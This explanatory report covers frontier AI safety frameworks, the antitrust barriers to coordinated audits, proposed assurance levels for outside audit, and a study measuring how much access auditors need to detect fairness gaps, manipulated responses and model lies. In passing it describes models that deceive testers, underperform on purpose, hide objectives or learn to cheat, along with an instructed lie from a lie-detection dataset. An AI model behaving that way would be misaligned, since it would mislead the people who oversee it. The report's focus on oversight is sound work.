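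Results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model usually scores higher if it can reason step by step, or if the testers count only the best of several attempts. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked these basic techniques. METR found that only seven of the twelve frameworks included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities. Two companies could therefore run the same test on equally capable models and report different scores.

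Sometimes the threshold itself is unclear. Anthropic's February 2026 policy set its threshold for automated research at two years of AI progress in one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers, and twice the research effort need not produce twice the progress. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of improvement.

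Safeguards are also hard to judge, because a filter that has survived a month of attacks may fail when someone invents a new kind of attack. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommended standard for safeguards against the simpler chemical and biological weapons, but says it "cannot make guarantees" because attackers adapt. Its policy now calls for a strong argument that a model is safe, but doesn't specify which tests would support that argument. Anthropic accepts that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would ultimately like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

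When tests are this uncertain, a company's interests can affect how it interprets the results. According to Williams and Freund, one justification for Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive mitigations or even a pause. A common standard with similar consequences would give every developer the same incentive.

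### What each company sells

The same rule can also burden one company much more than another. For instance, a standard requiring developers to run classifiers and be able to withdraw a model would rule out publishing weights. Experts disagree about publishing weights too. In the 2023 survey, 13.7% of respondents rejected the statement against unsafe open release, one of the highest levels of disagreement for any item.

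Smaller developers have reason to fear a standard written by the largest ones. After Dario Amodei called for a joint slowdown in September 2026, Cohere's co-founder Aidan Gomez described the plan as an attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape regulation. He objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Cohere competes with the companies he criticised, but the concern is reasonable because an audit with a largely fixed cost takes a bigger share of a small company's budget.

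In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, a French report on the slowdown proposals, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that the market already gives laboratories a strong incentive to correct their models, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, but less convincing for harm to other people. Hugging Face, for example, was not a customer for the research model that led the attack on it.

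Rivals do cooperate when a measure protects all their products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information to detect distillation, which here means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that they share it through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Each company benefits from the others' warnings without having to delay a release.

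### Competitor clauses

Some developers' safety frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its mitigations if rivals release comparable models without them. OpenAI announced such a clause in April 2025, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

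OpenAI starts with a stricter requirement that it may loosen if a rival is careless, while Anthropic starts with a looser one that it promises to tighten in certain situations, such as when its rivals are demonstrably careful.

Other developers, including Google DeepMind, take rivals into account less directly. Meta bases its thresholds on how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On one reading, a Meta model would fall below these thresholds if a rival's model already offered the same help.

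The argument for these clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve little. If a dangerous ability is already on sale elsewhere, a company that withholds it loses customers without making the public much safer. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not seem sensible "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company is also more honest if it includes such a clause than if it makes a firm promise it would break under pressure. OpenAI's conditions at least require it to announce the change.

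Fortune reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared. The danger is that one company could lower its standard to another's. Suppose companies A, B and C sell similar models and have strong, moderate and no safeguards, respectively. B relaxes its safeguards to just above C's level. A responds by relaxing its own to just above B's new level. A and B are each still more protective than the rival they responded to, as OpenAI's last condition requires, but A's safeguards are now close to C's level.

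The condition about overall risk may not stop standards from slipping, because once a dangerous model is on the market, each similar release appears to add little risk. The company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges how much risk its release would add. Anthropic's conditional promise can't lower its standard in the same way.

### Two companies and an audit

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A simple example shows how two companies that both value audits could end up without them. Companies A and B are each about to release a model, and each can have it audited first or skip the audit and release sooner. The payoffs below are hypothetical, with A's payoff first in each cell.

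| | B audits | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A audits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to audit. If B audits, A gets a payoff of 3 by auditing and 4 by skipping, because skipping lets it reach customers first. If B skips, A gets 1 by auditing and 2 by skipping. A therefore does better by skipping whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both audited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

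Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty $p$ on any company that skips the audit. Skipping is then worth $4-p$ if the rival audits and $2-p$ if it doesn't, while auditing is still worth 3 and 1. Auditing is therefore better in both cases when $p > 1$. With a penalty of 1.5, for instance, skipping is worth only 2.5 or 0.5, so both companies audit and neither pays the penalty.

The result can also change without a penalty if each company gets a large enough benefit that depends on both of them auditing. For example, an accident at either company might turn the public against the whole industry, so auditing only one model would leave both companies exposed. A benefit that A gets whenever B audits isn't enough, because A would get it even if it skipped its own audit.

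Suppose joint auditing has an extra value $v$, making it worth $3+v$ to each company. If $v$ is greater than 1, each company prefers to audit when the other does. But if one skips, the other still does better by skipping, since 2 is more than 1. Both auditing and both skipping are now stable outcomes. Joint auditing is stable only if both companies value it this much. If B still has its original payoffs, B will skip, so A will too.

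Which outcome they reach depends on trust. If A thinks there is a probability $q$ that B will audit, auditing is the better choice for A when

$$q(3+v) + (1-q) > 4q + 2(1-q)$$

which simplifies to $q > 1/v$. If $v$ is 2, A will audit only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so.

Anthropic has described its position in similar terms. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier also did so "in a verifiable manner". Verification would raise $q$.

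More companies make the problem harder. Suppose a developer has eight rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of auditing, and the shared benefit is lost if even one of them doesn't. The chance that all eight audit is $0.9^8$, or about 43%, which is too low to make auditing worthwhile for the developer if $v$ is 2. But real companies, unlike those in the example, release models repeatedly. If a company skips an audit this year, its rivals may skip theirs next year, which gives it a reason to cooperate now.

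### Whether companies keep their promises

A developer deciding how far to trust its rivals can look at how well companies have kept earlier promises, and that record is mixed. Uuk and colleagues note that the sixteen companies that promised safety frameworks at Seoul were supposed to publish them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted only twelve published frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not published one.

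In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its original policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work.

The lapses were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them. But a rival would have had to rely on Anthropic's account of both the lapses and the risk. Outsiders often have even less information. The 2023 survey found no public information on whether the leading companies had emergency response plans or assessed a model's risks before training it. Even if a company keeps a promise to do these things, its rivals have no reason to rely on that promise when they can't check it.

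### What competition law allows

The two companies in the example could try to solve their problem with a contract in which each promises not to release a model before an audit, and to pay the other more than 1 if it breaks the promise. Such a contract could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors that reduce output, and a promise to wait for an audit delays a product. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat agreements to slow AI development as limits on output or innovation. Existing protections for joint research would cover such agreements only partly.

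On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and asked to represent other paying customers. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal pact when they publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but say that a joint slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable. These are allegations, and public agreement with an essay is not obviously a contract. Still, the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even public support for a common standard.

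The developers disagree about how much the law restricts safety discussions between them. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Sam Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI had by then been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Those talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety rather than a general slowdown.

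Officials have mostly sided with OpenAI on whether AI developers need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, because this could protect them from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law was sufficient and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which reports his remarks, cites a 2014 government statement as a possible model. In that statement, the government told companies that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. But the statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, and an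 agreement to audit models before release affects timing.

The form of an agreement may matter as much as its purpose. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated aim. He thinks the laboratories should have emphasised joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases as a by-product. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and that existing doctrine protects them.

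AI developers could also be fined in Europe if they agreed on a set of safeguards and promised not to exceed it. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A minimum standard that each company could exceed would avoid this problem, but it would not resolve the question of delayed releases.

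Legal uncertainty was discouraging cooperation well before the lawsuit. Just Security, a law and policy publication, reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for not working together more. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, the companies were unsure what they could lawfully share even about distillation, where their interests coincide.

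Competition law better explains why developers have not agreed on release timing than why they lack shared tests. Officials have said little to suggest that rivals are barred from sharing a method for measuring a model's hacking ability. A company that wants more certainty about a specific plan can ask the Justice Department to review it, but a favourable response may not satisfy a cautious lawyer, because private plaintiffs can still sue.

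As a partial solution, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable reports that the proposal became part of a defence bill. As described, the exemption covers warnings between companies but not agreements about when to release a model. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether rivals who agree that safety requires them to slow or coordinate releases are engaging in ordinary cooperation under existing law or need special protection.

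## The case for outside audit and the developers' case for limits

Even if rivals could lawfully agree to have their models audited before release, they would still have to agree on what an audit involves. Many evaluators want deep access to the company and control over what they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI accept outside audit in principle, but each wants to withhold some information. The Trump administration would rather let the companies police themselves.

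### Why publishing more is not enough

One alternative to auditing is for developers to publish whatever outsiders need to judge a model's safety. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues argue that companies should publish more, but that this would not be enough. Some relevant details should stay confidential. For instance, a precise account of how a filter detects questions about weapons would help people get past it. Other details mean little without expert knowledge. The company also chooses what to publish, so readers can't tell whether it softened or left out a bad result.

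Brundage and colleagues expect private information to matter more over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous models inside the company or offer them to only a few customers. They may also publish less about their safeguards as criminals and governments misuse AI. When several models work on a problem together, it is harder to tell from the final answer how they reached it. More capable models may also deceive testers or underperform on purpose.

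An auditor can examine confidential material and publish only the conclusions, as financial auditors already do with company accounts. Brundage and colleagues add that outside auditors can catch problems a developer's own staff miss, because safety staff may come under pressure to narrow a test or approve a product early to meet a release date. They cite tests by British and American government institutes that found problems in models, which the developers then fixed before release.

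Those tests show that outsiders can find faults in a model, but they are weaker evidence on whether an audit makes a whole company safer. Financial auditing is a mixed precedent. Brundage and colleagues themselves cite the Enron and Wirecard scandals as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Several of the paper's contributors also work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which stand to gain work and influence if auditing spreads. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

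### Four levels of assurance

"Audited" could describe a three-week test or years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much the auditors checked for themselves.

Higher levels rule out more of the ways a correct finding can mislead. An audit might approve a company's main product without examining a riskier internal model. The company might loosen a filter after the auditors leave. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still help with them as part of an agent that breaks the work into small steps. A company might also have good security for its public service but leave its model weights poorly protected.

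At **AAL-1**, or limited assurance, auditors examine one system. They have black-box access to several versions of the model, and can read its chain of thought and switch its safety classifiers on and off. They run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, read some internal documents and interview a few key staff. They might discover that the model can write working attack code, or that the company's documents plainly contradict its stated policy. They would probably miss an ability that takes great skill to draw out, and they could not detect deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level. They concede that such limited work would not count as an audit in some other industries.

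At **AAL-2**, or moderate assurance, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, remove its safeguards to examine them, and check that the model they are auditing is the one customers use. They also compare written policy with practice by reading decision records and interviewing staff across the company. Such interviews might have exposed the weakness in how OpenAI handled the monitoring alert of 27 June. Auditors at this level can find carelessness and selectively reported results, but they may miss problems in areas they did not sample.

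**AAL-3**, or high assurance, lets auditors examine any system, process or decision over several years. They have white-box access to every model and continuous access to internal communications about safety and security. They review major training runs and releases as they happen, and track the company's computing power to detect large undisclosed training runs. Someone other than the company must pay them. They should catch most concealment, although a very sophisticated deception could still succeed.

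At **AAL-4**, or very high assurance, auditors assume the company may be trying hard to cheat. Several independently selected teams inspect its buildings at short notice, take apart samples of its hardware to look for tampering, and use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

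The costs below are Brundage and colleagues' own loose estimates, which they call highly uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | When feasible (January 2026 forecast) | What readers must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment | The sampled areas are typical, and the company isn't deceiving the auditors |
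| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These are fairly modest recommendations, since an audit at either level could miss deliberate fraud. The estimated fees are also small for companies that, according to Reuters, are seeking trillion-dollar valuations. For the largest developers, the staff time, delayed releases and exposed secrets probably matter more than the fees.

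### What evaluators ask for

In a public letter in September 2026, evaluators set out their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI.

The request for protection reflects how much evaluators depend on the companies they examine. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. A company can punish an unwelcome report by not inviting the evaluators back.

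Employees who talk to evaluators may worry too. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and a spokesperson said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but the dispute alone could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

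The AI Evaluator Forum had already published AEF-1, a set of minimum standards for evaluations and the contracts that govern them. Brundage and colleagues call it the first such standard for frontier AI. They report that it prohibits payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Evaluators must also be free to choose their own methods and decide what counts as success, rather than only confirming the company's reported test results.

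AEF-1 can be useful even when a company won't accept every condition. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises a report that uses the standard to document the conditions the team worked under, so readers can see where the contract fell short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, follows its own published rules, which expand on AEF-1. But the standard can't make a developer grant access, and a fixed fee doesn't fully protect an evaluator's independence, since the evaluator may still hope for more work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want alternatives to payment by the audited company.

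METR added its own proposal on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication of assessments, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

Dario Amodei made embedded evaluation the first step of the plan in his essay of 12 September. He pledged that Anthropic would host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and thezvi reports that Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. Altman called it "employee-like access", which Boise State Public Radio describes as access to the company's internal systems.

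Amodei also said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reports. OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

These phrases leave room for disagreement because employees don't all have the same access, and companies sometimes restrict even their own researchers, as OpenAI did after the July breach. METR suggested a more exact test in October, saying that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), which quotes the proposal, notes that this would include training code and the company's simulation tools. By that test, an evaluator studying deception should see roughly what the company's own deception researchers see.

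The publication pledge is also narrower than it may sound, because a right to publish key findings does not necessarily include a right to publish the evidence behind them. Without that evidence, other experts may be unable to check the findings.

Even so, the promises were specific enough for others to check OpenAI's contracts against them. Transluce wrote that the access in its November contract with OpenAI was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and thezvi concluded that OpenAI's first contracts did not meet Altman's commitment.

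### What developers want to protect

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff were working inside the company. In the announcement, it said that evaluators of the most advanced models need expertise, independence, freedom to publish and sufficient access, including information about how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

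Anthropic's main argument, which is close to that of Brundage and colleagues, is that it can't safely publish everything it knows, so it shows more to a few evaluators, who give the public reasoned conclusions. The company compared this to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that it called the comparison imperfect. An important difference is that bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

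Some of Anthropic's limits prevent METR's team from seeing customer data or legally privileged information. These limits are fairly easy to defend, since customers did not agree to an audit and a company may lose legal privilege by sharing privileged material with outsiders. The harder disputes concern information about the models themselves, which developers want to protect for security and commercial reasons.

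The security argument is that disclosing some details would help people do harm. Attackers could exploit a description of a safeguard's weak points, and thieves could use details of how a model's weights are protected. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish made a less familiar version of the argument in November, when he defended heavy redactions to a METR report on the speed of Anthropic's research. He said that a full account risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". In his view, faster progress elsewhere would worsen the dangers METR had described.

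The commercial argument is that rivals could profit from what an auditor learns. Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as commercially sensitive, and it withholds its models' architecture, or internal design, because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR, for instance, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters reports that measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

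Barring auditors from working with more than one company would reduce the risk of leaks. But Brundage and colleagues see an advantage in auditors who work with several companies, because they can compare them and spread good practice. Qualified auditors are also scarce, so exclusive assignments would leave fewer for everyone else.

Security and commercial concerns justify different limits on audits. Instructions for defeating a safeguard are dangerous if published, but much less so if only a vetted auditor sees them on a secure company computer. Security concerns therefore mainly support redacting reports and controlling how auditors work. Commercial concerns also support withholding training secrets from auditors, because a secret can be valuable to a rival even if only one person leaks it.

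The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. How a company rewards a model in training would interest its rivals, but it might also explain why the model learned to cheat. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish as saying that the material he redacted was both commercially sensitive and risky to share. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have made the same redactions for safety alone.

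Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should count the refusal against it, and the company should be able to challenge that judgment in arbitration. Anthropic's refusal to share architecture could be justified at the lower assurance levels, but it is hard to reconcile with AAL-3, where auditors have white-box access to every model.

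OpenAI argues more for a defined scope than for fixed exclusions. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the principles OpenAI published in September. The company and the evaluator should agree on clear questions, and the evaluator should get access in proportion to those questions, within legal, security and intellectual-property limits. Evaluators should be competent and independent, use transparent methods and protect confidential information when they publish. OpenAI would let them assess four areas: its arguments that models are safe to train and deploy, its most important safeguards, dangerous capabilities, and serious incidents of misalignment.

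A defined scope gives the audit a question that evidence can answer and keeps evaluators from collecting secrets they don't need. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to the tools and models "most important for assessing key, relevant and timely safety claims". But an auditor may not know at the outset which information will matter. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen an inquiry as problems emerge, because a company can pass a narrow audit while a serious risk lies just outside its scope. OpenAI's principle of proportionate access may also conflict with Altman's promise of employee-like access, since employees can often follow a problem beyond the question they started with.

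### Leaving it to the companies

CNBC reports that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he did not want to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. The voluntary accord he presented in September encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Self-policing can therefore include audits, but each company decides how its audits work.

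Mark Zuckerberg trusts market pressure, and Aidan Gomez distrusts rules shaped by the largest companies. Both views count against compulsory audits, but a better argument is that the science is immature. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Testing many interacting agents instead of a single model adds more sources of variation to the results. "It's a mess," she said. A law that required today's methods could make companies pay for tests that reveal little. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, also worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

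But poor tests weaken self-policing at least as much as they weaken outside audits. A company that checks its own model faces the same scientific limits and has a financial interest in the result. Critics told CNBC that relying on the companies was like asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

Compulsory oversight does not always hold an industry back. Brundage and colleagues note that aviation leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought flying could not reach its full commercial potential without federal safety standards. In the drug industry, by contrast, approval before sale became mandatory only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. These examples weaken the assumption that oversight and growth must conflict, though they do not prove that AI audits would help the industry.

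Brundage and colleagues share some of the administration's caution about government. They doubt that most public agencies could recruit enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they don't want any single institution to control AI oversight. They would have private auditors conduct most audits, while governments set minimum requirements and punish negligent auditing. They also want most developers to take part, so that the burden doesn't fall only on careful companies.

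### Where the positions part

- Access: Evaluators want to follow a problem wherever it leads. OpenAI wants to agree on the questions first, and Anthropic keeps its model architecture back.
- Cost: Supporters of deep audit accept higher fees and more staff time in return for greater confidence. Developers also count leaked secrets and delays as costs, and small companies may struggle to pay at all.
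- Publication: Anthropic and OpenAI agree that evaluators should control their findings. The dispute is over who decides what is confidential, and how much evidence a company may remove.
- Independence: Developers currently choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Brundage and colleagues want safeguards against this dependence, including payment from another source at the highest levels.
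- Compulsion: The Trump administration prefers voluntary audits. Amodei has called for laws that require independent testing, and AVERI endorsed an Illinois law that will make audits compulsory for large frontier developers from 2028.

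## How much access an audit needs

Developers would have less to lose from audits if auditors needed only black-box access, which lets them query a model and see its outputs but not examine its inner workings. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than this. In the same year, Cen and Alur argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is a necessary minimum. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum may not be enough for a rigorous audit. A company deciding whether to give auditors more access also needs to know how much that access would improve the audit.

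A 2025 experiment gives some indication of how much access an audit needs. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al.) describes a game in which teams with different access searched a language model for a hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but that the team without them did not find it using only the API, the channel through which customers' software sends requests to a model.

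This result supports giving auditors deep access, but the successful team had both the weights and the training data. If the data alone revealed the objective, a developer could have shared the data without the weights. Because teams could only win or lose, the result also gives little evidence of how close the API team came, or whether more time or more questions would have made up for its limited access.

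### Putting a price on access

Goyal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford set out to measure such trade-offs by varying three resources: access (how much of the model's workings the auditor can see), data (how many queries the auditor can make) and compute (the size of the program that analyses the responses).

That program, called a probe, is a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. The researchers trained it on examples with known correct answers, then tested it on new ones. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. At the next level, it also received the model's confidence in that answer. After that, it received the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its computation, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input.

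The researchers tried every combination of the three resources, with 64 runs of each. This gave a score $P(\ell, n, p)$ for access level $\ell$, $n$ queries and a probe with $p$ parameters. A level curve joins combinations with the same score, as a contour line on a map joins points at the same height. If one curve passes through both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many queries, the auditor can use either and do an equally good audit. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit.

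| | Fairness gaps | Manipulated responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Audit question** | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer return the model's real response? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| **Models audited** | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| **Data** | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
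| **Probe size** | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| **What helped most** | Data and compute | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

### Fairness gaps

A classifier sorts cases into categories, as a bank's software might approve or refuse loans. The fairness gap is the difference between the shares of two groups, $A=0$ and $A=1$, that receive a "yes":

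$$\Delta = \left|\Pr(\text{yes} \mid A=1) - \Pr(\text{yes} \mid A=0)\right|$$

If the software approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers with a wide range of gaps and used the probe to estimate each gap.

Extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Extra access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

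Basic statistics explains most of this. The gap is a property of the model's answers, so an auditor who sees the answers already has the right kind of evidence and mainly needs more of it. Suppose an auditor simply compares approval rates in two random samples of $n/2$ people, and the true rate in each group is about one half. The standard error, or typical sampling error, of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1/4}{n/2} + \frac{1/4}{n/2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

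which is 0.5 with 4 queries and 0.1 with 100. Looking at hidden layers doesn't make the sample any larger. A developer facing this kind of audit therefore has a good case for offering more queries and keeping the model's internals private.

### Manipulated responses

In the second task, the developer cheats by returning the model's response to a different case from the one the auditor asked about. For example, a bank might hide a refusal by sending back the model's approval of a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues made the cheating hard to spot by choosing a similar case with the opposite answer but about the same level of confidence.

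The probe's score was its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. With only the model's answers, the probe scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries it had. On average across all amounts of data and compute, the confidence score then added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the layer nearest the input added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing.

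The average with full access was only about 0.69, partly because it includes probes that had just one query per model and did little better than guessing. Extra queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the model's answers. This is the study's best evidence that black-box access is insufficient.

The access the auditor needed also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In another version, the researchers picked the nearest case with the opposite answer without matching the confidence. The classifier was almost undecided about those cases, so its confidence score alone was enough to detect nearly all the cheating. A dishonest developer that knows what the auditor can see could plan its deception around that.

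The classifiers in these two tasks were tiny. Each took five numbers as input, had hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, and learned from artificial data. The fairness result should hold reasonably well for larger models, because sampling error doesn't depend on a model's size. The manipulation result is less certain to hold, particularly the finding about which layers help.

### Lies by language models

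For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used versions of the open-weight models Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies. In the main setting, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a separate instruction tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. When told to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a kind of Kyrgyz cuisine. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model otherwise gets that question right. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instruction.

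There were more than 5,000 transcripts for each model, based on about 450 statements. The researchers set aside 30% of the statements for testing, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them.

On average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. One layer gave most of the benefit, which is encouraging for developers who want to limit access. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without hidden layers and about 0.06 with them.

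Suppose a developer makes an auditor two offers. One is 100 transcripts with a single hidden layer, and the other is 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layer, only the probabilities the model gave to its words. With the largest probe, the average scores were:

| Model | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | Transcripts needed to replace the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
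| Mistral | 0.849 | 0.883 | Between 560 and 1,000 |
| Gemma | 0.930 | 0.932 | Nearly 3,000 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.915 | More than 3,000, if possible at all |
| Qwen | 0.983 | 0.884 | More than 3,000, if possible at all |

For Gemma, the two offers are on almost the same level curve:

$$P(\text{one hidden layer},\ 100) \approx P(\text{word probabilities},\ 3{,}000)$$

The auditor could replace the hidden layer with about thirty times as many transcripts. For Mistral, no more than ten times as many are needed. For Qwen, 3,000 transcripts come nowhere near replacing the layer. A rule that sets the right level of access for one model could therefore require too much or too little for another. An auditor who gets both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts does better than with either one, averaging 0.98 across the four models.

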